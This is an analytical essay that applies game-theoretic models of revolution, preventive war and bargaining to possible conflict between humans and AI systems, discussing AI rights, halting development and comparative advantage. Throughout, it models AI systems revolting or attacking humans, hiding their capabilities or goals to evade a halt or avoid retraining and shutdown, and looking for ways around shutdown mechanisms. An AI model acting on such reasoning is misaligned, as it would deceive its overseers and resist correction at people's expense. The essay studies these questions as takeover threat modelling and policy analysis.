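The incumbent will also bargain from a weaker position later. If the excluded party's strength eventually rises to 0.9, the incumbent will keep 0.1 per period. Granting a smaller right today wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since a party that could take 0.9 by force would have no obvious reason to settle for a right worth 0.5. Delay makes the incumbent worse off only if an early agreement could change how the other side behaves once it is strong.

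Letting the excluded party expect rights without saying when they will arrive creates another danger. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, models an autocrat who can offer temporary payments or share power permanently. Sharing power guarantees the opposition a minimum income and improves its chance of winning a later revolt. An opposition that expects such a deal may accept a payment for now and wait.

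Under some conditions, this leads to a stand-off. The ruler could put off the deal forever if the opposition always waited, but the opposition would revolt if it knew that no deal was coming. Paine finds that the ruler then shares power only some of the time, while the opposition sometimes accepts payment and sometimes revolts. Conflict can therefore break out even though sharing power would have prevented it. Humans who told AI systems that rights would come "eventually" could create the same risk.

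Delay also assumes that whoever is strong enough to revolt today will benefit from being stronger tomorrow, which may not be true of a system facing replacement. Suppose that a revolt today would still bring such a system 3.0, but that it has some chance of missing the later gains entirely. The value of waiting shrinks accordingly:

| Chance of missing the later gains | Value of waiting | Payment needed today |
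|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | None |
| 0.4 | 3.24 | None |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 2.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 1.92 |

The system waits without any transfer as long as this chance is below about 44 per cent. Between 44 and 63 per cent, a temporary transfer can persuade it to wait. Above 63 per cent, the transfer would have to exceed 1, the most the incumbent can offer in one period. The system then needs a lasting right or some other assurance about its future, like a party with a transitory threat. A system that expected its successors to pursue its goals would have much more reason to wait, even if it would not itself survive.

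Finally, the excluded party has to forecast its own strength. Angeles doubts that the poor, at the height of their power, could have recognised that it was about to fade. AI systems might misjudge their prospects too. A system that wrongly believed its strength would stay at 0.3 would want 0.3 today, which humans could easily give. But if it wrongly believed its strength was about to vanish, it would revolt despite having good reason to wait, because it would value a revolt at 3.0 and humans could offer at most 1.

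## The case for halting a rise in the other side's power

A rising party is usually willing to wait, but the incumbent grows relatively weaker in the meantime. An incumbent that expects to lose enough power will want to stop the rise. In the standard model of preventive war, it can do that only by attacking.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives expected shifts in power as one explanation for wars that both sides would have preferred to avoid. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) describes a version in which a declining state and a rising state divide a territory. In each round the declining state either attacks or proposes a division, and the rising state can accept the proposal, reject it or go to war. War ends the game, and the winner keeps the whole territory. Both states know in advance how much stronger the rising one will become.

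### What the declining party gains by fighting early

As before, the two sides divide a benefit worth 1 in each period and the discount factor is 0.9, so the discounted total is 10. The incumbent is the declining party and makes the offers. A war costs each side 0.1 per period from then on, whoever wins. A party with an even chance of winning can therefore expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period, or 4 in total.

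Suppose the excluded party's chance of winning is 0.2 today but will jump to 0.8 next period and stay there. An incumbent that attacks today can expect 0.7 per period, which is worth 7.0. If it keeps the peace, it can at most take the entire benefit today. From next period on, the excluded party could get 0.7 per period by fighting, so it will accept nothing less, which leaves the incumbent with 0.3. Peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to the incumbent, so it attacks.

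The war leaves the excluded party with only 1.0, and both sides would have preferred a split of, say, 8 and 2. But that split would require the excluded party to accept about 0.22 per period once it was strong enough to take 0.7. It would have no reason to accept this, and the incumbent can foresee that.

A smaller rise doesn't cause a war. If the excluded party's chance stops at 0.4, it can insist on only 0.3 per period, and peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 to the incumbent. This is slightly more than the incumbent would get by attacking, so it accepts its decline.

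Powell derives a general condition for this model. If war costs each side c per period, the incumbent is certain to prefer war when

βΔ > (1 − β)p + c + βc,

where p is the excluded party's present chance of winning, Δ is the coming increase and β is the discount factor. In the example, Δ has to be more than about 0.23, so a jump to anything above roughly 0.43 brings war. For very patient parties the condition is close to Δ > 2c, which means that the shift has to be larger than the two sides' combined cost of fighting. That cost is what peace saves. The cheaper a war would be, the smaller the shift that can cause one.

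Attacking can be worthwhile for the incumbent even if the jump is uncertain. If the excluded party's chance will either jump to 0.8 or stay at 0.2, attacking is worthwhile if the jump is more than about 39 per cent likely.

On the other hand, the 7.0 is an average over a gamble in which the incumbent has a one-in-five chance of losing everything. Powell assumes for simplicity that states don't mind risk. Humans who thought defeat by AI systems would be uniquely terrible would attack only if they expected a larger shift in power, provided they thought that not attacking would lead to a bad bargain rather than a later defeat.

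### A rise in several steps

Now suppose the excluded party's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in three steps of 0.2. Each step is too small to cause a war if the rise ends there, but the incumbent still attacks in period 1:

| Period | Excluded party's chance of winning | Incumbent's value of attacking | Incumbent's value of lasting peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
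| 3 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

In period 4 the excluded party will be able to secure 7.0 by force, which is worth 0.9³ × 7.0 = 5.1 in period 1. Whatever the two sides agree before then, peace can leave the incumbent at most the remaining 4.9. The incumbent could also take the whole benefit in period 1 and attack in period 2, but this is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.5. By period 3 it would be too weak to gain from attacking.

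An incumbent that looked only one period ahead would miss this. The political scientist Colin Krainin has studied preventive war in response to such long-term shifts.

The speed of the rise still matters. If the same rise took nine equal steps, peace would be worth about 7.3 to the incumbent, and it wouldn't attack. The other side would end up just as powerful, but the incumbent would have more good years first. Slowing a rise can therefore remove the incumbent's motive to attack preventively without stopping the rise.

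It is uncertain how often real shifts are large enough. Powell reports his earlier view that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to explain wars in this way, but adds that realistic numbers are very hard to choose for such a simple model. The three-step example weakens this doubt a little because a series of modest changes can add up, but a rise that takes decades may still be too slow.

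### How revolutions and preventive wars are alike

Powell argues that models of revolt by the poor and of attack by a declining state rely on the same mechanism. Two parties divide a stream of benefits but cannot commit to future divisions, and the share that each could secure by force changes over time.

He turns this into a test that adds what one party could secure by fighting today to the present value of what the other could secure by fighting next period. If the sum is more than everything there is to divide, no peaceful arrangement can satisfy both. When the excluded party's chance jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, the sum is 7.0 + 6.3 = 13.3, but there is only 10 to divide. When the rise stops at 0.4, the sum is 9.7 and peace is possible. The test misses some cases in which peace fails. In the three-step example, the sum never reaches 10, yet the incumbent attacks.

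One model Powell examines is Fearon's account of long separatist wars. In it, the government is usually strong but occasionally weak for a while, and the rebels can fight effectively only during those periods. A weak government can't buy the rebels off, for the same reason that temporary transfers fail in the franchise model, so the rebels fight while they can. Powell's test gives exactly the same condition for war as Fearon's analysis. That condition also matches the one in the preventive-war model when the parties are very patient.

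His formal comparison with Acemoglu and Robinson covers coups by the rich. It does not cover the decision to extend the vote, which is better understood as a solution to the same problem.

### Whose promise fails

The preventive-war example becomes an example of a transitory threat if the two parties swap places. Suppose the excluded party has a 0.8 chance of winning today, but that chance will fall to 0.2 next period and stay there. Revolting today is worth 7.0 to the excluded party. The most it can expect from peace is 3.7, because the incumbent will soon be able to keep 0.7 per period by force.

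| | Transitory threat | Rising threat |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded party's chance of winning, now and later | 0.8, then 0.2 | 0.2, then 0.8 |
| Party about to weaken | Excluded party | Incumbent |
| What that party gets by fighting now | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| The most it can get from peace | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Party whose promise fails | Incumbent | Excluded party |

In both cases, the party that is weak now but will be strong later can't make a believable promise unless the other side expects to regain its advantage often.

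A lasting right can therefore solve the problem of a fading threat without solving that of a rising one. The right guarantees the excluded party a minimum, which is what a party with a fading threat needs. But an incumbent facing a rising party needs a limit on what that party can later demand, and the right doesn't set one.

Power can also shift because one side gives up the chance to strike first. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* shows that this can produce the same result even if neither side is growing. A party that negotiates when it could have attacked by surprise gives the other side a chance to attack first. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits and both sides are very patient, no settlement is safe once a party's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first. Salib and Goldstein's game is an extreme case, since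 an attack there always succeeds against a side that isn't attacking.

### How fast AI systems might gain power

The case for halting AI development depends on how fast AI systems are likely to gain power, because the size of the shift matters so much in these models. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks they could gain power very fast. He considers much the same moderately powerful systems as in his article with Salib.

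He argues that humans can expect such AI systems to become far more powerful, and so can't trust them to keep a deal made today. Humans might attack before the systems gain that power, or the systems might anticipate this and attack first.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift in power. Researchers have found that language models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly once a model is large enough. And AI systems may increasingly help build better AI systems, so each improvement speeds up the next.

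These arguments make it plausible that AI capabilities will grow quickly, but the models depend on the chance of winning a conflict. The first two findings are about prediction errors and test scores, and Goldstein himself warns that there is no obvious way to convert a test score into a chance of victory. A system could get much better at mathematics and still depend on power stations that humans control. Its chance of winning might then hardly change for years, and jump when it no longer needed them.

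Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in power. He cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that leaders take a rapid shift to mean that their rival will end up far ahead, and that such a shift leaves them less time to find allies or reach an agreement. He also cites later work by Fearon to suggest that the parties can manage gradual shifts by bargaining. But that work concerns power that changes because of the concessions themselves. The three-step example shows that when power grows regardless of what the parties agree, even a fairly gradual rise can lead to war.

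Levy also thinks the preventive motive is much weaker when the rival has limited room to grow and is unlikely to overtake the leading power. This fits the case where the rise stops at 0.4. A believable limit on AI capabilities could therefore keep the peace even if it allowed some further growth.

The models also assume that both sides know each other's chances of winning, and Goldstein doubts that humans and AI systems would agree about them. The two have never fought, and AI systems may have an unfamiliar mixture of strengths and weaknesses. He expects humans to be overconfident, since many people doubt that AI systems could ever be more than obedient tools. Overconfidence could strengthen or weaken the preventive motive. Humans will be more willing to attack if they overrate their present strength, but they won't see any need to if they don't believe that AI systems will become dangerous.

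Better information wouldn't necessarily make war less likely. Delay gives humans time to learn what AI systems want, but they might learn that no concession they could accept would satisfy the systems. Powell interprets British policy in the 1930s this way. Britain made concessions to Germany while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it became more certain. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demands in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

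### Stopping development without attacking existing systems

In the preventive-war model, a declining state can stop its rival's growth only by defeating it. Humans may have another option, because AI systems don't simply grow by themselves. Developers could stop training more capable systems and keep running the ones they already have. Goldstein makes a similar recommendation, to limit the growth of AI capabilities and prevent AI systems from improving other AI systems.

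In the numerical example, halting the rise is much better for the incumbent than attacking. If the excluded party's chance of winning stays at 0.2, it can get only 0.1 per period by fighting. The incumbent can concede that amount and keep 0.9 per period, for a total of 9.0, compared with 7.0 from attacking and 3.7 from allowing the rise to continue. The excluded party gets a total of 1.0 whether the incumbent halts the rise or attacks, so halting avoids the losses from war and leaves the excluded party no worse off than an attack would.

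If the other side's power stops rising, the threat it poses stays constant, so small regular payments can keep the peace without either side having to rely on a promise.

However, the halt has to come early. If the excluded party's chance reaches 0.4 before the halt takes effect, peace is worth 7.3 to the incumbent, slightly better than an attack. If the chance rises in steps to 0.6 first, peace is worth only about 6.0, and the incumbent would rather attack at the start. So even if humans promise to stop AI development eventually, they might still be tempted to attack now.

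Maintaining a halt may also be expensive, because humans would have to monitor data centres and prevent secret training, possibly for a very long time. Powell describes a related problem in which a state that has to spend heavily on defence every year may prefer to fight once and save the money afterwards. In the example, an incumbent that had to spend more than 0.2 per period to maintain a halt would do better by attacking. Expensive monitoring can thus lead to war even when the balance of power isn't changing.

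If humans deleted every advanced AI system but kept the knowledge and computers needed to build more, developers could soon train replacements. Humans would still have to halt development after such an attack. In the preventive-war model, the loser disappears for good, so the 7.0 overstates the value of an attack that isn't followed by a halt.

The two actions also give existing systems different reasons to resist. A system facing deletion loses everything if it does nothing. A system that learns humans won't train any successors may lose nothing, and could benefit if a successor would have replaced it. But a system that hoped to improve itself, or that shared its successors' goals, would lose a great deal. The excluded party in the example could expect 6.3 before the halt and only 1.0 after it. It isn't yet strong enough to get more than 1.0 by force, but it has a strong reason to evade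 the halt, perhaps by hiding how capable it is.

Some measures fall between the two. Goldstein lists Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of preventive action. Israel used force against a source of future power rather than against Iraq's entire existing military. Disabling a data centre before anyone had trained a new system in it would be comparable, though it might still convince existing systems that they would be attacked next.

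### Who would carry out a halt?

The discussion so far has treated humans as a single player, but a halt would require many companies and governments to cooperate. A developer that stopped alone would lose customers and influence to its rivals. All the developers might be better off if everyone stopped and the others compensated the leader, but the others might stop paying once the leader had given up its advantage.

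Powell finds a similar problem inside states. In his model, a ruling faction may choose war because victory would help it stay in power, although the country would be better off with a settlement. Suppose the faction keeps everything the country gets while it holds office, war destroys a fifth of the prize, and the country has an 80 per cent chance of winning. If the faction has a 50 per cent chance of staying in office in peacetime, and victory would raise that chance above about 66 per cent, the other state can't offer it enough to keep the peace.

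Political incentives could lead to an attack on AI systems when a halt would have been enough. Goldstein worries that leaders might blame AI systems for job losses and start a conflict to distract voters. The same incentives could prevent a halt if a government thought AI development would keep it in power. We can't predict what any particular company or government will do from a preventive motive that humans share as a group.

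### Gains that a halt gives up

The strongest reason against halting is that AI development may increase the total benefit. The example so far assumes a total of 1 to divide in each period. If more capable AI systems doubled this to 2, a permanent halt would forgo nearly half of the combined benefit to humans and AI systems.

Even so, the incumbent may halt development. Suppose the excluded party's chance of winning rises to 0.8 as the benefit doubles, and the costs of war double too. The excluded party can then insist on 1.4 per period, leaving the incumbent with 0.6. Continuing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 to the incumbent, less than the 9.0 it gets from a halt. Both sides would be better off if development continued and the excluded party accepted 1.1 per period. But the incumbent wouldn't believe a promise to accept 1.1, because the excluded party could take 1.4.

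If the benefit tripled, the incumbent would keep 0.9 per period after the excluded party took its share. Continuing would then be worth 9.1, so the incumbent would allow the rise without any promise. Growth can therefore make a halt unnecessary if it is large enough to compensate humans for their smaller share.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, studies this problem in a model where humans and AI systems bargain over resources. The AI's share depends partly on how much it still needs human labour and infrastructure, and on how much each side would lose if bargaining broke down. The AI may also care about human welfare to some degree, which Mohseni calls its alignment. A bargain guarantees humans only what they would get without an agreement, which may be less than they had before AI existed. Humans can therefore lose from the rise of AI even without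 a war.

The halting part of the model has two periods. After the first, humans can stop the transition to more capable and independent AI, and both sides then keep what they had under the first bargain. If humans let the transition continue, the two sides bargain again, usually with the AI in a stronger position. Mohseni proves that humans halt whenever the second bargain would give them less than the first. If they would halt at a given level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level at which the two sides could still reach an agreement.

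Some of these halts are wasteful, because a different second bargain would have left one side better off and the other no worse off. Mohseni shows that wasteful halts disappear if the AI can make a binding promise in the first period to give humans a share in the second. The excluded party's inability to make such a promise leads to a halt here, just as it led to war in the earlier case.

One of his numerical examples shows how much a halt can waste. The AI's capability rises from 2 to 100 between the periods, and resources held by humans become more productive. When the AI's alignment is fairly high, humans get all of the resources in the first period. In the second, they would need only 30 per cent to be equally well off, which would leave 70 per cent for a far more capable AI. Yet humans may halt the AI's rise because they expect to get less than 30 per cent.

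Making the AI care more about humans doesn't always help. Mohseni calculates how often wasteful halts occur across a range of possible second-period conditions:

| Alignment of the AI (0 to 1) | Share of cases with a wasteful halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | None |

Moderate alignment makes the first bargain so good for humans that they are more reluctant to risk it. Humans can count on doing at least as well in the second period only when alignment is almost perfect. The percentages are shares of the cases he tested, not estimates of how likely a wasteful halt is. The alignment figures depend on how the model measures each side's welfare.

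The result also depends on the AI wanting what humans have. Mohseni accepts that humans would be no worse off than before AI if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. He thinks this is unlikely if the AI's goals are open-ended, since it could always use more land, energy and materials. But if its goals can be satisfied, humans have less to fear from a later bargain and less reason to halt its rise in power.

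A halt in Mohseni's model is permanent, which makes it look more wasteful than a pause would be. If humans could resume development once AI systems were able to make believable promises, they would postpone the gains rather than lose them. With a discount factor of 0.9, each period of delay would reduce the value of those gains by a tenth. A pause is worth this loss only if humans use it to find a way for AI systems to make such promises, because otherwise they will face the same choice when it ends.

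## The case for conceding early, while humans still have leverage

Humans could also let development continue and make concessions while they are still clearly the stronger side. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans should grant AI systems contract, property and tort rights before they have to. In the franchise model, by contrast, an elite concedes because the poor are dangerous, so humans would seem to have no need to grant rights to AI systems that pose little danger.

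### When rights should arrive

"AI Rights for Human Safety" sorts AI systems by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, however much its goals conflict with theirs. GPT-4 is one, because its developer could switch it off at once. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. Moderate-power systems fall in the wide range between these two, and the paper's prisoner's dilemma describes systems of this kind.

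Granting rights to a low-power system does little for safety because the system poses little danger, and waiting until a system has high power is too late. Salib and Goldstein therefore argue that rights should be granted no later than when the first system reaches moderate power. Since nobody is likely to know exactly when that moment is near, they would rather be early than late. The best date may be as soon as systems can use the rights to their own benefit. Most American states let children cancel their contracts because children make foolish bargains, and AI systems have made some too, as when a customer talked a chatbot into an 80 per cent discount on an £8,000 order.

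The best objection they can think of is that granting AI systems rights early might be irreversible, because society would come to depend on AI property and contracts. They reply that humans would probably want to withdraw the rights only after something frightening, such as a failed takeover, and that the rights would then be unlikely to prevent their withdrawal.

The deadline also assumes that a moderate-power system without rights will attack fairly soon. A system that expects to grow stronger has reason to wait, so humans may have more time than the deadline allows, though their own position would weaken during that time.

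### Two ways the game can end

Even in Salib and Goldstein's model, granting AIs rights doesn't guarantee cooperation. It turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best by going after the stag if the other does too, but otherwise does better by going after a hare.

An appendix to the article contains a small example. Humans and AI systems can trade for three rounds. A round in which both honour their contracts is worth 4 to each, so full cooperation brings each side 12. A side that attacks while the other is trading ends with 10 and leaves the other with nothing. If both attack, each gets 2. Leaving out the option of cheating on a single contract, the payoffs are as follows, with humans first:

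| | AI systems trade | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trade | 12, 12 | 0, 10 |
| Humans attack | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each side does best by copying the other. If the other side trades, trading yields 12 and attacking yields 10. If the other side attacks, trading yields 0 and attacking yields 2. Mutual trade and mutual attack are therefore both equilibria, meaning neither side can gain by changing course alone.

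Trade is better for both sides, but it isn't clearly safer. A side that thinks the other is equally likely to trade or attack can expect 6 from either choice, so the two tie. Salib and Goldstein nonetheless call cooperation risk-dominant here, meaning that it is the better bet for a side unsure of the other. In their main example, a one-sided attack brings 5,000 and mutual attack 1,000. At equal odds, trade must then be worth 6,000 to match attack, which takes 2,000 exchanges. Their calculation uses 1,667, which is enough only if each side is nearly certain that the other will trade.

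The example also assumes that an attacker ends with 10 in total, whatever it has already earned. If it kept the 8 from two rounds of trade and attacked in the third, it would end with 18. Both sides would foresee this, and trade would unravel. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation requires trade with no fixed end. A safer reading treats the 12 as the value of all future trade and the 10 as the value of attacking now.

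### Does an early grant reassure AI systems?

Much of the danger in a stag hunt comes from doubt about what the other side will do. If AI systems think there is a 60 per cent chance that humans will attack, their expected payoff is 4.8 from trading and 5.2 from attacking, so they attack. If an early grant of rights lowers their estimate to 30 per cent, the expected payoff is 8.4 from trading and 7.6 from attacking, so they trade.

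An announcement of good intentions wouldn't convince AI systems, because humans who planned to attack would make the same announcement. Their payoff would be 10 if the systems trusted them and only 2 if the systems were suspicious. Salib and Goldstein think an early grant of rights is more convincing because humans give something up by making it. Humans could force low-power systems to work for them and keep everything the systems produce, whereas contracts oblige them to share. Game theorists call this a costly signal, an action that a party would take only if its apparent intentions were real.

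However, accepting a loss may not be enough to show that humans are sincere. Sincere humans gain 10 from being trusted, since they get 12 instead of 2. If a surprise attack would give humans 13 instead of 2, those planning one would gain 11 from being trusted, so they would accept any loss that sincere humans would accept to earn trust. An early grant separates the two groups only if humans who plan to attack lose more by making it.

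It could be, if it led human businesses to depend on AI suppliers, because a later attack would then be less profitable. If the losses reduced the value of an attack by 2, from 13 to 11, even these humans would prefer to trade.

That protection is hard to reconcile with Salib and Goldstein's answer to the worry about a point of no return. AI systems have less reason to feel reassured by rights that humans could easily override in an emergency, but if humans couldn't easily override them, granting them early is riskier than the article suggests.

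The two sides might also learn more about each other. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) expects AI agents with goals of their own to appear well before any AI could take over the world. If developers retrain or shut down every system that reveals such goals, the systems have a reason to hide them. A system that could legally own property and make contracts could state its goals and bargain over them. Barnett adds that humans would lose little from the policy if AI systems shared their goals, because the systems could donate their earnings to people they wanted to help.

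One critic in the discussion of the essay compared conceding rights to giving burglars money so that they won't have to sneak around at night. Whatever the law allows, a system that wants more will look for ways to cheat. Barnett replied that the law can set limits that most agents do better by obeying. A system about as capable as a human that wanted as many paperclips as possible would get more of them by earning money and buying them than by stealing and risking deactivation. The reply is persuasive for systems of roughly human ability, but the risk of deactivation shrinks as systems become more capable.

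### When attacking pays more than trading

Growing capability changes the payoffs in the stag hunt. A stronger AI can expect to win more often and to lose less in the fighting, so the 10 it would get by attacking cooperative humans goes up. With the other payoffs unchanged, the AI needs more and more confidence in humans before it will trade:

| AI's payoff from attacking cooperative humans | Chance of a human attack below which the AI trades |
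|---|---|
| 8 | 67% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 11 | 33% |
| 11.5 | 20% |
| 13 | It never trades |

Once the AI's payoff from attacking humans who trade passes 12, mutual trade is no longer an equilibrium. If that payoff is 13, for example, the AI does better by attacking whether humans trade (13 rather than 12) or attack (2 rather than 0). Humans can work this out, so they attack too, and each side gets 2 instead of the 12 it would have got from mutual trade.

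Reassuring the AI can't solve this problem, because the problem no longer comes from the AI's doubts about humans. An AI that was completely sure of human goodwill would still attack. It would gain from humans' trust, since it can get the payoff of 13 only by attacking while they cooperate.

The 12 could also rise if more capable systems gained more from trade. Cooperation lasts as long as trade is worth more to the AI than attacking.

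### Reassuring AI systems or binding them

Humans might concede early to reassure AI systems about what humans will do, or to bind AI systems to terms that will still hold once the systems are stronger. Salib and Goldstein's argument about signals concerns reassurance, which a system needs when its threat is transitory. When the threat is rising, humans mainly need to bind the AI, but granting it a right doesn't by itself limit what it can later demand.

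Rights can help indirectly by giving AI systems something to lose. As Salib and Goldstein point out, the law can't deter a system that already expects its owner to delete it, because no penalty would make it worse off. If a system had money and the right to do business, a court could fine it or bar it from a line of work, as happens to dishonest lawyers, and could fit the penalty to the offence. Legislators could also attach duties to the rights, such as requiring systems to record how they use computing power and to share copies of their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Humans would then have a better chance of noticing a shift in power before it was complete. But owning property might itself make the systems more powerful.

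Fines and licences work only while humans can enforce them. If a court could reliably take 2 from an attacker, the attacker's payoff would fall from 13 to 11 and trade would be an equilibrium again. But a court can't punish a successful attack, just as it can't enforce a contract not to attack. It can punish only smaller offences that might help prepare for an attack, such as falsifying records.

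Barnett suggests a different restraint, which wouldn't depend on human courts. People support norms that protect the elderly partly because they expect to be old themselves. AI systems may likewise expect newer systems to overtake them, and so have a reason to support a norm against harming less capable agents, including humans. Early rights might help this norm form, because the first AI systems to own property would have a reason to protect it from their successors. A system that expected to remain the strongest, or whose successors would share its goals, would not have this reason to support the norm.

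### How long trade protects humans

If neither courts nor norms restrain a strong AI, it may still keep its agreements because it profits from them. In Mohseni's model, this protection is limited. Humans and an AI that doesn't care about them divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI gives up resources only in return for what humans add to its output. If it could produce 60 per cent of its potential output without them, they add at most 40 per cent, so it will leave them at most 40 per cent of the resources.

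Mohseni compares this with the share that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI existed. That share falls as AI makes resources more productive in human hands. In the version he uses for calculations, humans who can do five times as much with the same resources need only a fifth of them. A deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other then exists only if the AI's independence, the fraction of its potential output that it could produce alone, is below a limit:

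| Productivity of resources in human hands, compared with before AI | Share humans need | Limit on the AI's independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 50% |
| 5 times | 20% | 80% |
| 20 times | 5% | 95% |
| 100 times | 1% | 99% |

If the AI has to leave humans a larger share than this just to keep their labour and infrastructure working, the larger share sets the limit.

The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition, because it increases what the AI can produce alone and what it can produce with human help by the same factor. An enormously capable AI could leave people well off if it still needed them to build its chips. If an AI needed nobody, even a less capable one would have no reason to do so, however productive humans became, because anything it left to them would be a loss to it. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how far AI systems still depend on human labour, chips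 and power, as well as how capable they are.

Humans also have leverage if they can impose costs on the AI when bargaining fails. In Mohseni's model, this cost adds directly to the share the AI will concede. An AI that could produce 90 per cent of its potential output alone, and would lose 15 per cent of that potential in a conflict, will concede up to 25 per cent of the resources.

Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to inflict such damage. One is a system for shutting down dangerous AI everywhere, which would be useful even if it worked only some of the time. Another is an emergency mechanism to cripple the production of advanced chips. This might hurt AI systems badly while doing modest harm to humans, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware.

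The cost matters in proportion to the AI's output. A loss that equals 30 per cent of output today will equal only 3 per cent after a tenfold increase. A mechanism that disabled a fixed fraction of all advanced chips would lose less of its force as output grew than one that destroyed a fixed quantity, provided that the AI didn't learn to disarm it. Mohseni also points out that an AI held back only by such costs would do better without humans. It would therefore have good reason to look for a way around those costs.

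Humans may not get a good deal even when one exists. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will concede only enough to keep humans working, or to match what they could expect if negotiations failed, whichever is worth more to humans.

### The reply from comparative advantage

Salib and Goldstein expect humans to remain useful even to an AI that outperforms them at everything. They illustrate this with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. The accountant has a comparative advantage because the work she gives up to do the return is worth less than the work the lawyer would give up.

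The economics writer Noah Smith has made the same argument about human jobs, and Salib and Goldstein apply it to an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If computer chips are its scarcest resource, it might hire people to maintain its servers so that its chips can keep searching for primes. It could pay them with something that took it little computing to produce, such as the formula for a vaccine.

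The argument depends on which resource is scarcest. People need energy to live, but not AI chips. An AI short of energy would do better to maintain the servers itself and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would relieve the shortage, perhaps by developing fusion power, and that chips would then be the bottleneck again. According to Mohseni, Smith notes that an AI could also gain from starving humans to make more AI, if energy can be turned into more computing.

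Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage lets humans add something to an AI's output, but doubts that this is enough. To be as well off as before, humans must add a larger share of output than the share of resources they need. Suppose that human work always frees 1 per cent of an AI's chips. If the AI's output grows a hundredfold, so does the value of that work, which is why Salib and Goldstein expect trade to become more valuable as AI systems grow more capable. But the AI will still give up no more than about 1 per cent of the resources in exchange. Humans could live well on that if AI had made resources more than a hundred times as productive for them, but Mohseni thinks technology can reduce the land, food and energy that people need only up to a point.

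Competition among humans could reduce their share further. An AI that can get the same work from many people doesn't have to pay any of them more than they could expect without the job. Humans would get more of the value if they bargained as a group, or if they controlled something the AI couldn't get elsewhere. In the second case, the benefit might go only to the few who controlled it.

Salib and Goldstein concede that granting AIs rights would not protect humans from a sufficiently powerful AI. If it could defeat humans with trivial losses and had no work worth giving them, it would gain nothing by continuing to trade. They think only an extraordinary system could do this, because its weapons would have to kill people while leaving everything valuable intact, and work too quickly for humans to destroy resources out of spite. They think humans' comparative advantage could last until then.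 Mohseni's condition suggests that trade could stop protecting humans much earlier, because an AI could do without them well before it was close to all-powerful. It might only need robots that could run the whole supply chain for chips.

### Would an AI that didn't need humans harm them?

An AI that no longer needs humans doesn't necessarily want to fight them. Barnett argues that as humans lose influence, they become easier to harm, but AIs also have less reason to harm them. Hunter-gatherers stand in the way of few people's plans today, but many people would have reason to oppose them if they ran the world's major governments.

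Wild animals are a less comforting comparison. People seldom see them as rivals but still destroy their habitats to make room for farms and roads. Barnett thinks humans would fare better because, unlike animals, they can negotiate, make agreements and organise. They might also enhance their abilities enough to keep a place in an economy run by AI.

Mohseni expects an AI with open-ended goals to want what humans have. Such an AI could harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Similarly, people weren't hostile to horses and mules, but the number of these animals in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them.

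The critic who brought up burglars also objected that a peaceful settlement might amount to extortion. AI systems could demand payment for leaving humans alone, and raise the price as humans had less to offer. Barnett accepts that this might happen but expects humans would still be better off than if AI had never existed, because the economy would be so much larger. He thinks humans could secure a comfortable retirement even in less than ideal outcomes.

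Mohseni uses the same standard, so the disagreement is about whether the new wealth would reach humans. Retired people live on pensions and savings even though they no longer produce anything, because other people enforce their claims. Humans could live the same way only if something still made AI systems respect human property after human work had lost its value.

### What humans can obtain while they can still halt

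Mohseni recommends building such safeguards, which he calls commitment devices, while humans can still halt the rise of AI. Humans are in the best position to insist on a binding promise before the AI becomes strong.

The earlier example, in which AI development doubles the total benefit, shows how much timing matters. Humans can secure 9.0 by halting development, which leaves the AI with 1.0. If development continues without a binding agreement, humans can expect only 0.6 per period once the AI is strong. With an enforceable agreement made in advance, they would let development continue for anything above about 0.89 per period. The AI would accept any terms that left humans less than about 1.89, because it would still get more than from a halt. Both sides therefore prefer a deal between those two figures to a halt, but once humans can no longer halt development, they can obtain only 0.6.

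Humans could offer a weak AI system property and contract rights in exchange for limits that it would find hard to escape later. The system would value these rights because it couldn't get them any other way. A strong system might be able to take by force most of what the rights would give it, so it would concede much less for them. If humans granted rights early without conditions, purely as a sign of goodwill, they would lose this leverage.

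Neither Mohseni nor Salib and Goldstein describe a reliable way to hold a much stronger AI to its promise. Mohseni warns that the AI might outwit whatever enforced the agreement. If a second AI enforced it, humans would depend on that AI's goals. If developers built the constraint into the first AI, they would have to solve much of the problem of giving it reliable goals. The system that accepted the terms might also not be the one that later became powerful, so its promise would do little for humans unless it bound the models that replaced it.

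## Whether granting rights speeds up the shift in power

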